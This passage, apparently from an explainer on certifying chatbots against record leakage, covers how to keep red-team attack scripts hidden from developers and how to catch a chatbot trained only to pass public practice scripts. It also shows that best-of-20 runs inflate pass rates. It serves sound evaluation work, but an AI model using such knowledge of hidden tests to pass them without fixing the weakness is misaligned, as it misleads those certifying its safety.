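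Hiding the attack scripts is harder with a chatbot that runs on the developer's own computers. The tester has to send them to the chatbot, so the developer's logs contain all of them after one run. The tester can run a copy of the system on separate computers, use a secure environment that neither side can look into, or retire each set of scripts after one use.

Developers could still check their own work with a public practice set that resembles the hidden one. If a chatbot leaks no records on the practice scripts but 40 out of 1,000 on the hidden ones, the developer has probably trained it to pass the practice scripts without fixing the underlying weakness.

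Secret scripts don't stop a developer from taking the test repeatedly, so the shop still needs its rule that the first complete run decides the result. A chatbot with a true leakage rate of exactly 1% has about a 1% chance of passing a single run, but about an 18% chance if the developer can publish the best of 20 runs. Developers may also fix a chatbot and try again, so a certificate should state how many times they took the test, including failed attempts.
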